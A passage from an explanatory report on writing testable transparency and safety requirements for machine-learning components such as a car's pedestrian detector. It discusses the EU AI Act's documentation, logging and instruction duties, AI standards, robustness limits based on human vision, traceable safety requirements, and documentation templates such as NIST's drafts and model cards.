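- During **hazard identification**, the team ranks the inputs that influence the model most and records possible dangers in the hazard log.
- During **verification**, the team compares explanations of individual results with what clinicians would expect.
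- During **clinical evaluation**, clinicians judge whether they can understand and use the explanations.
- Before **release**, the safety case summarises these findings and links them to its safety arguments.
- During **use**, the organisation checks whether the explanations change over time, which may be a reason to review or retrain the model.

Suppose a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, relies heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a particular blood test. Doctors often order that test because they already suspect sepsis, so the model might miss patients whose doctors don't suspect it. Ranking the model's inputs by influence could help the team find this hazard early.

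The comparison with clinicians' expectations is less convincing, because a wrong explanation can look medically sensible. A correct explanation can also look strange if the model has found a real sign that doctors don't use. If the team accepts only familiar explanations, it may approve the wrong model. The checkpoint would need separate evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

Gigiu derived the framework from regulations and published research and illustrates it with a simulated sepsis system. The proposal is therefore conceptual and contains no evidence that the checkpoints prevent harm in a hospital. It also overstates how much AI differs from ordinary software by describing AI outputs as variable even for identical inputs, which is true of some systems but not of a deterministic one like the pedestrian detector.

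### Articles 11 to 13 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out information duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 11 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to prepare technical documentation before selling it and to keep this up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. They include:

- the system's purpose, architecture and general logic
- the main design choices and the reasons for them
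- the origin of the training data, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the tests, their metrics, and dated reports signed by the people responsible
- the system's limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes and risk management
- a plan for monitoring the system after sale

Much of this would work well for the pedestrian detector, because the carmaker can describe its images and tests without being able to interpret the network. The harder item is Annex IV's requirement to describe what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider can explain each coefficient in a formula that has three, but with ten million parameters it might describe only the settings that engineers chose by hand, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept that. A drafter who borrows the list should specify which parameters it covers.

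Article 12 requires the system to automatically record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and check its operation. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. A court case about a crash could easily begin after the logs have been deleted, so a safety standard may need to require longer retention for serious events.

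The word "events" also leaves a gap. Software that fails to detect a pedestrian registers no event, so a log of its detections and braking commands could be formally complete without showing the miss.

Article 13 requires that the deployer, the person or organisation using the system, be able to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and "where applicable" its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. As with the FDA's "when available", a provider can argue that the last duty doesn't apply to an opaque network.

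The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A taxi company would count as a deployer, but someone driving their own car to work would not. A drafter who copied Article 13 into a vehicle standard would therefore have to add private drivers, who need the warning about night-time performance just as much.

A provider that fails in these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also contains duties about quality. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

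### Cars, aircraft and the new dates

The AI Act doesn't apply these articles directly to cars or aircraft. It groups cars and aircraft with other products that already have their own approval systems, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those products. Article 108 does this for aviation, which is why EASA's proposal covers the same subjects as the Act. Similar provisions apply to the type-approval laws for cars, under which an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it.

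For now, emergency braking has to pass track tests under rules such as UN Regulation No 152. Those tests can show that a car stops for a dummy crossing the road, but they cannot replace information about the training images. The AI Act itself does not require the carmaker to prepare an Annex IV file for its detector, though a drafter can still use the Annex as a checklist.

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, its duties applied directly to medical devices. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed dates and details in the Act. Niestadt (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission proposed the Omnibus to solve implementation problems and reduce the burden on companies. The proposal also amended the EU's civil aviation regulation.

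The Act's duties for high-risk AI now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses it lists individually, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, providers can use Annex IV to plan for compliance, but nobody has tested how strictly authorities will interpret phrases such as "general logic".

### The missing European standard on transparency

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these phrases more precise. The European Commission describes the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and may publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a reference is published, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding part of the law, which is called a presumption of conformity.

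CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the standards for the AI Act, fell behind schedule. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The Commission has now cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December. The standard covers quality management under Article 17, so it gives no presumption of conformity with the duties on documentation, logs or instructions. Providers have to interpret Articles 12 and 13 themselves until the Commission cites the planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (draft number prEN 18229-1).

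Outsiders can't easily follow that work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that large companies dominate the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes.

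In its reply, the Commission defended its supervision, noting that seven of its officials follow the committee's work and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It also argued that it cannot interfere with the technical content of standards that meet the legal requirements. It had earlier told the campaign group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with this. In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) requested a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not legally binding.

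A wider reform may eventually help. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would increase transparency and make some standards free to access. Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

The complaint matters for the standards' content as well as for fairness. If a draft allowed a provider to meet Article 13 with a two-page manual, safety researchers outside the committee might find out too late to object.

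### Comparing the forms of clause

The table includes the assurance case as the open alternative.

| Form of clause | What it demands | Who checks | What counts as failure | What it can miss in a non-decomposable component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | An argument backed by evidence | An assessor | An unsupported claim or an unanswered doubt | A weakness that neither the developer nor the assessor thought of |
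| Software objectives, as in DO-178C | Links between requirements, code and tests | The aviation regulator | A missing link or untested code | Most behaviour that comes from the parameters |
| Learning objectives, as in the EASA paper | Evidence about data, training, tests and explanations | The aviation regulator | An unmet objective with no accepted alternative | Behaviour in conditions absent from the requirements and tests |
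| Information for authorities, as in Annex IV | A file on design, data, tests and risks | Authorities or assessment bodies, though some providers assess themselves | A missing, outdated or false entry | Whether the disclosed weaknesses are acceptable |
| Information for users, as in Article 13 and the FDA principles | Instructions on use, performance and limits | Authorities and device reviewers | Missing or misleading instructions | Weaknesses that the manufacturer hasn't found |
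| Explanations as safety evidence, as Gigiu proposes | Outputs of explanation methods in safety documents | A clinical safety officer | An explanation that conflicts with clinical expectations | A plausible explanation that doesn't match the model's computation |

The retraining with posters raised the miss rate at bus shelters from 1 to 3 per cent (invented figures). A complete Annex IV file could report the new images and an excellent average result without mentioning bus shelters, and the higher miss rate there would remain.

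A learning objective would help more if it required separate results for people in front of pictures of people. The carmaker would then have to find the increase, which would count as a failure under a stated limit of 2 per cent (also invented). But someone must first think of that condition. With an assurance case, the developer must at least defend the choice of conditions, and an independent reviewer might ask about posters.

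Requirements for fixed information are the easiest to check but the hardest to use as a safety threshold. They work best for facts that don't depend on how well the model performs, such as the source of the images, the labelling rules and the model version installed in the car. Objectives are better for results that must reach a certain standard, provided the regulator sets or approves the target. If the developer alone sets the target, an objective gives little more protection than a disclosure.

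Complying with these clauses does not identify the parameters that caused a particular miss. Requiring manufacturers to identify them may only encourage persuasive stories. It is safer to require the camera frames, the exact model version and the means to rerun the model on those frames, so that investigators can at least reproduce the miss and find out which changes to the image prevent it.

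## Wording a requirement that can be tested

A requirement such as "The model shall be explainable" cannot be tested because it does not specify what an assessor should check. A carmaker could respond with a picture of the pixels that most influenced one detection. One assessor might accept the picture and another might reject it, and neither would be wrong.

### Repairing "the model shall be explainable"

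The clause needs a reader. An engineer, a driver and an accident investigator want different information, so suppose the drafter chooses the investigator.

A testable requirement must also specify the question an explanation has to answer, and "Why did the car not brake?" is too broad. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations of which input features a model used from those that also cover how training led it to use them. It also separates explanations drawn from the decision process itself from those that an outside method constructs by observing inputs and outputs. For accident investigation, it calls for explanations drawn from the actual process and traced back to the training data. A carmaker can't yet promise that for a neural network, so a binding clause should require it to show only in which frames the detector marked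 the person and what the braking controller did with those marks.

The clause should apply in any light or weather, even outside the operational design domain, because an investigator will want the log of a crash in fog that the system was never meant to handle.

It is better to test whether somebody can answer the question than to require "sufficient information", which would bring back the original dispute. A laboratory can stage events with a dummy and make its own recording of the detector's output. An investigator then answers the question using only the car's log, and the laboratory compares the answers with its recording. The recorder is ordinary software, so there is little reason to tolerate errors.

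The table gives the finished clause, with invented figures. A test slice is a subset of tests that share a safety-relevant condition. The four lighting slices are day, dusk, lit night and unlit night.

| Part of the clause | Wording for the investigators' log |
|---|---|
| Reader | An accident investigator who did not help to develop the car |
| Question | In which frames did the detector mark the person, and what did the braking controller do? |
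| Conditions | Every collision, automatic braking and hard braking by the driver, in any light or weather, from 10 seconds before the event to 5 seconds after it |
| Measure | The number of staged events in which the investigator, using only the log, answers correctly for every frame |
| Threshold | All 60 events, 15 in each lighting slice; in 5 of each 15, the laboratory suppresses the detector's marks to imitate a miss |
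| Evidence | An independent laboratory's report, with the car's log and the laboratory's recording of each event |
| Consequence of failure | The manufacturer may not release the software version until it has corrected the recorder and passed 60 new events |

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, arrive at some of the same parts by comparing existing definitions. Their final definition says an explanation is provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The target group, the thing explained and the context correspond to the reader, question and conditions in the table. They also list ten requirements (R0 to R9), which cover matters such as presentation, content, timing and correctness. The list has no thresholds, evidence or consequences, and they describe it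 as high-level and incomplete. They apply it to two imagined scenarios at a road junction, including one in which an ambulance driver asks for a safe route across.

Their correctness requirement suits hand-written software better than the detector. An explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, and they assume that engineers built the system from such models. But nobody has a readable, provably correct model of how the detector recognises people. The word "measurably" is still worth copying, because the manufacturer would then have to test the explanation on its readers.

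### Specifying a task that nobody can fully define

The laboratory can compare a log with its own recording. The detector's behaviour is harder to test, because somebody has to decide who counts as a pedestrian. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a University of York survey (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. Labelled data don't fully solve the problem, because people can label inconsistently. In one experiment cited in the survey, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time on average. People are probably more consistent about pedestrians than about web pages, but they could still disagree about a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a passenger climbing out of a taxi.

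The survey recommends a partial specification, with monitoring in use to cover some of what it leaves out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) includes such a specification for SMIRK, the open-source braking prototype on which Borg and colleagues tried the EU's checklist. The paper also includes a complete safety case for the prototype's learned component.

SMIRK's operational design domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. This removes many hard questions, such as how to count the people in a crowd, but it also limits the requirements to a simulated world without dusk, rain or parked cars.

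The SMIRK data requirements use the same four qualities as BSI's stop sign example: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The SMIRK team adapted them from earlier work and removed the word "sufficient". The images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. An assessor can check those ranges with a short program. However, a requirement that says "all" can overstate what the data covers. The images must also show an upright pedestrian from all angles, but the team's scripts for people crossing the road use seven angles between 30 and 150 degrees. A clause that specified steps of 20 degrees would have described the data more accurately.

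Performance limits come next. When the radar tracks an object less than 4 seconds from collision, SMIRK's recognition component must meet these limits, among others:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent.
- It misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false detections at a rate of at most 0.1 per cent per image.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.
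- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

Robustness requirements extend these limits to pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. The word "upright" excludes someone who has fallen in the road, which is a severe restriction, but one that readers can see in the wording.

### Limits taken from human eyesight

Robustness clauses often don't specify how much fog or blur a component must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human performance. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the component's decision either.

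They measure the change by its visual effect, because the same setting can help or harm. Brightening a dark photograph reveals objects, whereas brightening a pale one hides them. Their scale runs from 0, for a change that is invisible or improves the image, to 1, when no visual information survives. For changes between these extremes,

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains.

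About 2,000 online participants viewed photographs for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, defocus and noise. They used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind, and five people judged every image. They then looked for the amount of change at which human performance fell significantly. For frost, human accuracy did not fall significantly up to a visual change of 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a component's average accuracy on images altered within this range must be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement compares the component's answers before and after the change, so testing it doesn't require correct labels.

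None of the 13 models they tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but this says less than it seems to. A model passes only if

L + 1.645σ ≤ 0

where L is its estimated loss of accuracy and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Since σ is always positive, a model has to do measurably *better* on altered images in order to pass. One that truly lost nothing would fail about 95 per cent of the time. The model ResNet50 went from 99.53 per cent to 99.08 per cent under noise, which may be an acceptable loss. A drafter should write in a small permitted loss, such as half a percentage point, and test against that.

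The requirement is also purely relative, so the clause needs an absolute limit as well. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that satisfies the requirement while being correct on one in three original images and one in three brightened ones. A drafter cannot just copy the thresholds. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a set of low-resolution images, so the carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images like those from its own camera.

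A larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 kinds of image change with 7,718 participants, who sorted the images into 16 categories. None of the 21 models matched human accuracy across the full range from intact to destroyed images, and the gap was widest for blur. With one type of noise, the three best models were more accurate than people, but only above a visual change of 0.85. Newer models may do better.

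The scoring method may last longer than those results:

score = 1 − (average human lead) / (average human accuracy)

The human lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead, so good results on easy images can't make up for poor ones on difficult images. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time throughout, while a model is right 100 per cent of the time on the clearer half of the range and 80 per cent on the rest. Both average 90 per cent, but the human lead averages 5 points and the model scores only 0.94.

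Looking at a photograph for a fifth of a second is not much like driving, and the scale covers only changes to pixels, not situations such as a child half hidden by a van. One reason to treat human performance as a minimum is that emergency braking exists for moments when the driver has failed to react, so a detector that misses the same people a driver misses would add little.

### From a lane departure to an accuracy score

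A threshold should follow from a hazard. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to derive every number for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The car travels at 31 metres per second on an American highway. A neural network finds the lane markings, and other software tracks the lane and steers.

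Each requirement for the learned component follows a fixed order: context, condition, metric, acceptance criterion, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. An ordinary template would produce a requirement such as "when markings are visible, output their positions", which doesn't limit how often the network may be wrong or for how long.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
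| Perception | Never misjudge the sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for over 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Lane detector | Keep within limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and how long errors last |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared error below 0.66 m |

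Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

The accuracy requirement cannot be traced to the calculated error limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, so they let the failure probability grow by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. They calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then choose 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite other protections in the system and offline test results, but give no calculation for this figure. The recall and precision limits still use the 2.7 per cent.

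That percentage is doubtful too. They leave the full derivation to later work, but this product reproduces their result:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With P = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible for a probability. If they are capped at 1, the permitted error rate becomes roughly 24 per cent. The position limit is also faulty, because mean squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, so keeping the typical error to 0.66 metres requires a limit of about 0.44 m².

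Even a correct accuracy figure would not control the hazard by itself. A model that is right in 89 per cent of frames could still be wrong in every frame on wet concrete. Shahbeigi and colleagues want developers to eliminate such systematic failures, and they treat any reproducible failure during validation as a reason to repeat the safety process.

A reader can find these faults because the case study links nearly every step to a written justification. Few projects do this. SMIRK has a matrix with a cross wherever a data requirement supports a safety requirement. The row for the 7 per cent miss rate has a single cross, under the requirement to include all types of pedestrian, and no explanation of why that requirement is enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical methods for tracing requirements in machine learning. They suggest "satisfaction arguments", which explain why the lower-level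 requirements are enough to meet the higher-level one.

The case study also divides the operational design domain into partial domains. The team starts with one simple set of conditions, such as sunshine, and adds others until together they cover everything that affects the model. The team keeps a record of attributes it considers irrelevant, perhaps air temperature. A drafter who uses this method should consider combinations of conditions, because tests in daytime rain and on dry unlit roads don't cover rain in the dark. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the data requirements and the treatment of confidence to future work.

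### A behaviour requirement for the detector

For the imaginary car, the central requirement could read as follows (all figures are invented):

> Within the operational design domain, the detector shall miss at most 1 pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, at 95 per cent confidence, in each of four lighting conditions: day, dusk, lit night and unlit night.

An encounter begins when a person in or entering the car's path is at least 60 pixels tall in the image. It counts as a miss if, when the true time to collision reaches 1.2 seconds, the detector has marked the person in fewer than four of the last five frames. "At 95 per cent confidence" means that a detector whose true miss rate is above the limit would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. Meeting this condition takes about 3,000 encounters per slice, even with no misses.

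The words "in each" matter because a single average could hide a serious failure at night. Suppose 95 per cent of the encounters take place by day, with 0.5 misses per 1,000, and the other 5 per cent on unlit roads at night, with 8 per 1,000. The overall rate would be 0.875 per 1,000.

Counting encounters also avoids an ambiguity in both SMIRK's 7 per cent limit and BSI's stop sign requirement. Under SMIRK's limit, for example, the misses may be a few scattered images of every pedestrian or every image of a few pedestrians. SMIRK's rule on five consecutive images partly resolves this, and the definition of a miss above is partly based on that rule.

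The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that marks a person in every frame never misses anyone. The carmaker could accept at most one unnecessary automatic braking event per 100,000 kilometres in each slice. SMIRK's hazard analysis supports having both limits. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking.

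The clause should also cite the calculation that derives the 1 in 1,000 figure from the hazard. SMIRK's 93 per cent comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that 93 per cent was workable for SMIRK, but that check does not show that it is safe enough.

The consequence of failing the requirement needs some thought. The detector in earlier examples misses 4 per cent of pedestrians on unlit streets, 40 times the new limit. Switching off emergency braking on those streets would remove protection from the 96 per cent of pedestrians it does detect. A sensible clause would require a warning and forbid the carmaker to claim that the system works on unlit streets. Emergency braking could stay active there as long as it met the limit on unnecessary braking.

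### Requirements for certifiers, developers and drivers

Together with the investigators' log, three more clauses make up the car's transparency requirements. Their figures are invented too. The first is for certifiers:

> For each hazard, the manufacturer shall give the certifier a trace from the hazard through the safety requirement, detector requirement, data requirement and test slice to the result. Each link shall include a written reason why the lower item is enough to satisfy the upper one. A program shall confirm that no link is missing. The certifier shall check every link where a number or unit changes, and 40 others chosen at random. If the certifier rejects a reason, the requirement above it counts as unverified.

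A program can find missing links, but certifiers have to judge the reasons themselves. Two certifiers may still disagree, but at least they would disagree about a particular sentence. The rule on numbers and units would have led a certifier to the weak points in the lane-centering study. The clause doesn't specify the format of the trace, which the rules on records cover.

Developers need to know what provokes a miss:

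> For every pedestrian missed in a release test, the developer shall reproduce the miss with the same frames and model version, and identify a triggering condition. The condition counts as confirmed if the detector misses at least 10 people in 200 new encounters where the condition is present and at most 2 in 200 similar encounters where it is absent. The developer shall give the certifier both sets of results and review the data requirements for every confirmed condition. If the developer confirms no condition within 30 days, the safety case shall list the miss as unexplained, and release shall require the certifier's written consent.

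Suppose the detector missed a man carrying a large box. In new tests, it misses 24 of 200 people with boxes and 1 of 200 without them. The developer still doesn't know how the network handles boxes, but does know which images to collect. Without the new tests, a developer could declare the original image to be its own triggering condition. For some misses, nobody will find a triggering condition, and the clause should allow for this, because a developer under pressure could otherwise invent one. The work should be manageable, since a detector that meets the behaviour requirement will produce only a few misses in each slice.

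Drivers need something much shorter:

> The manual and the dashboard shall show a notice listing every condition that drivers are likely to meet and in which the detector fails the behaviour requirement or has no test results. The manufacturer shall have an independent laboratory show the notice for two minutes to 100 licensed drivers who do not work for the manufacturer and whose ages match those of its customers. For each of six situations, at least 90 of the drivers shall correctly say whether the detector is less reliable in that situation. The laboratory shall report the answers. If the notice fails the test, the manufacturer shall rewrite it and have it tested on different drivers before selling the car.

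At least two of the six situations should be ones where the detector works well. Otherwise the carmaker could pass with a notice saying that the system may fail at any time, which is true but doesn't help drivers. Sheh and Monteath suggest that, for ordinary users of something like a service robot, an explanation they will accept may be better than the true one. Following that suggestion here would be dangerous, because a driver may rely on the notice when deciding how fast to drive at night.

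SMIRK has no equivalent of these clauses. The team gave interpretability medium priority, and none of the numbered safety, performance or robustness requirements obliges anyone to inform a certifier, investigator or driver. The omission does little harm in a research project that publishes its code, documents and 185 gigabytes of images, but a commercial supplier is unlikely to publish as much unless a clause requires it.

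### Clauses that a poor detector could pass

A precise clause can still require the wrong thing. Suppose a drafter requires "a saliency map for every detection". A carmaker can comply with maps that nobody has checked. A missed pedestrian also produces no detection, so the clause requires no map for the cases that matter most. To find such loopholes before publication, the drafter can ask a colleague to design the worst product that would still comply.

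A threshold is misleading without its population, the set of cases to which it applies. SMIRK permits false detections in 0.1 per cent of images, but this limit applies only while the radar tracks an object on a collision course. Without that condition, the limit would apply to the whole journey and permit one false detection every 100 seconds at ten images per second. The test population matters as much. SMIRK reports separate results for female pedestrians, but the only woman in its final test data is a computer-generated figure in business clothes, so even thousands of images of her reveal little about how well SMIRK detects other women.

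Other clauses are sound when written but become outdated. A few years ago, a drafter might reasonably have required a minimum score on ImageNet-C, a well-known set of altered photographs with five preset strengths for each kind of change. Shen and colleagues examined nine of these kinds and found that ImageNet-C covered only 33 to 59 per cent of the range of visual change. Developers had also already tuned leading models to the kinds of change in it. When tested over the full range of one type of noise, two models swapped places in the ranking. It is safer to state the required property in the clause, for example "accuracy at every level of blur through which a driver can still recognise a person", and the current test in an annex with a review date. Assessors then have a definite test to run, and the committee can replace it without revising the requirement.

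## Specifying the records that replace design documents

The certifier's clause requires a trace from each hazard to a test result, but the drafter still has to specify the documents that connect them. For the braking controller, these are the documents that a reviewer of ordinary software already reads. The detector needs a substitute for each of them, and no substitute provides everything the original document would.

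| Ordinary software | Nearest record for the detector | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Data specification: the people, roads, light and weather that the images must cover | A rule for cases that no image shows |
| Detailed design | Dataset provenance and labelling rules: where the images came from and who counts as a pedestrian | Confidence that the network follows the same rules as the people who labelled the images |
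| Architecture and code | Network architecture, training configuration, random seeds and parameter file | The ability to read what the program will do |
| Minutes of design reviews | Model selection log: the candidates the team trained and its reasons for choosing one | A technical reason for the choice, since often one candidate simply scored better |
| Unit tests | Evaluation by test slice | The link from a failed test to the faulty part |
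| List of known faults | Known limitations | The prospect of repairing one fault without disturbing anything else |

Labelling rules need version numbers, just as code does. Suppose the carmaker decides halfway through a project that a child in a pushchair counts as a pedestrian. Unless somebody relabels the older images, they will train the network to ignore such children, and a reviewer who sees only the current rules will not notice.

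A random seed is the starting number for the program that makes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the images. With the seed, the data and the configuration, a team can repeat a training run, though often not exactly, because processors round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. With three significant digits, 1 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 from left to right, but 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. A clause should therefore identify the released model by a hash, a short code that is computed from the parameter file and changes if any parameter changes. For a repeated run, the clause need only require similar results in every slice, within a stated tolerance.

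The selection log matters because a team that tests enough candidates will eventually find a lucky one. A detector that only just exceeds the limit of 1 miss per 1,000 encounters has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the team tries 20 such detectors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Candidates tested on the same images tend to miss the same people, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5 per cent. The log should record every use of the release test, including the failures.

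### Datasheets, model cards and ISO/IEC standards

Most current templates are based on two research proposals. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling and maintenance, including who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, which cover a model's intended use, its training and test data, and its results for different groups and conditions. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum result.

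ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy of information that people may need about an AI system. A drafter can use it to name the items in a clause, but has to decide separately which items a safety assessor must receive. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures for qualities such as completeness and balance, Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality, and further parts cover processes and governance. Each organisation chooses its own targets, so a carmaker could follow the series and still collect too few images of unlit roads. A drafter should check the ISO catalogue for current editions before citing either.

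### NIST's draft templates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a draft standard on documenting datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) published the first full version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and calls the next revision ["possibly final"]. It then plans to submit the text to the American committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI, so an international standard could still take some time.

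The model template has eight main fields, including intended use, design, training and evaluation. Only the first, which identifies the model, is required. A document that gave only the detector's name and version could therefore conform.

A stricter "default profile" recommends the fields on training and evaluation, but a document can conform without them. The dataset profile requires a description of what the data contain and how they were assembled. If the dataset has a defined task, the profile also requires the results of quality checks. A carmaker could therefore have to report checks on its images without having to report any tests of its detector.

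The profile mechanism is more useful to a safety drafter than the profiles themselves. Anyone may write a profile that adds fields to the template or makes optional fields compulsory, but a profile may not relax the template. A profile for emergency braking could require labelling rules, seeds, a selection log and separate results for each lighting condition.

Such a profile would have to make up for two limits in the draft. The templates are for public documents, which should leave out proprietary information, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect regulators and business partners to need more. The draft also defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. In the detector, the network gives each image region a score, and the detector marks a person if the score reaches a separate threshold. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 (invented figures), the detector will miss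 more people, even though the model as the draft defines it has not changed.

NIST originally considered covering whole systems. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) narrowed the scope to datasets and models because, according to the 2026 draft, documentation practices for whole systems are less mature.

### What carmakers ask of their suppliers

Ford, General Motors and Stellantis work together on research through an organisation called USCAR. Its guidelines, set out by Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay (2023), in *DL-SPICE*, specify what a supplier should hand over with a learned component, and emergency braking is one of their examples. The carmaker provides the requirements and describes the function that will use the component. The supplier then documents, among other things:

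- the sources of the data, the amount discarded in cleaning, the labelling method, and the distribution by place, weather and time of day
- the architecture, software libraries, training settings and training progress
- test results for all the inputs that the carmaker specified, including known difficult cases
- any difference in performance between the trained model and the converted version that runs in the car

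The guidelines also recommend including examples that are likely to fool the component, such as banners with pictures of people. With such examples, the imaginary carmaker would have discovered the problem with advertising posters before any of its cars braked for one.

Much of the wording uses "may" where a binding clause would need "shall". The list of training details includes the number of passes through the data and the type of processor, but not the random seeds or the candidates that the supplier rejected. The dataset needs enough examples only of conditions in which the specification requires high performance, so a carmaker that forgets to specify unlit roads may receive a detector barely trained on them and have no grounds for complaint. Li and colleagues kept the guidelines light because the technology was immature, and hoped the guidelines would develop into an automotive standard.

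DL-SPICE is based on Automotive SPICE, which carmakers use to assess how well a supplier develops software. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) adapts version 3.1 to the training of machine learning components. Where a software developer would describe the architecture, the developer of a learned component records the number of layers, the optimiser (the method that adjusts the parameters) and the type of training data. The developer keeps evidence for every practice and explains it to an independent authority.

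One adapted practice is to document traceability between the requirements and the architecture. It is hard to see what this documentation could contain for a single network, because a requirement to detect pedestrians at night does not imply any particular number of layers.

Morikawa and Matsubara rate the process they proposed in 2020 as fully dealing with quality management, but as no help with specifying requirements, checking that the implementation matches them, or verifying the component from the inside. Automotive SPICE has since added machine learning processes in version 4.0, so a drafter should start from that version and treat the 2020 proposal as background.

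### How completely developers fill in the forms

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of AI models, and each model there can have a README file that serves as its model card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found that roughly one in three models had no README in December 2025 (753,881 of about 2.3 million).

They also compared the headings in smaller samples with NIST's 2025 outline. A file passed if at least one of its headings partly matched a heading in the template, which is a very lenient test. Among 39 of the most popular models, 54 per cent passed for the model template, compared with 35 per cent of 92 more typical ones. Some files that failed may have given the same information under different headings, and the comparison does not show whether any of the information was accurate.

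The two most frequent words in all the files were "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's blank form has "More Information Needed" in its empty fields and many developers upload it unchanged. Other results of the word count look unreliable. It shows no occurrences of "robustness" in the 1.6 million files, but it also shows none of common words such as "number" and "which".

A car supplier with a contract to fulfil will probably do better than the hobbyists who upload many of these models, but a clause that requires only a completed template still invites the same behaviour. The clause should treat a placeholder as a missing record and require the certifier to check a random sample of entries against the underlying files. For example, the certifier could pick 50 images and confirm that their source, date and labelling version match the dataset record.

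### When the carmaker buys the model

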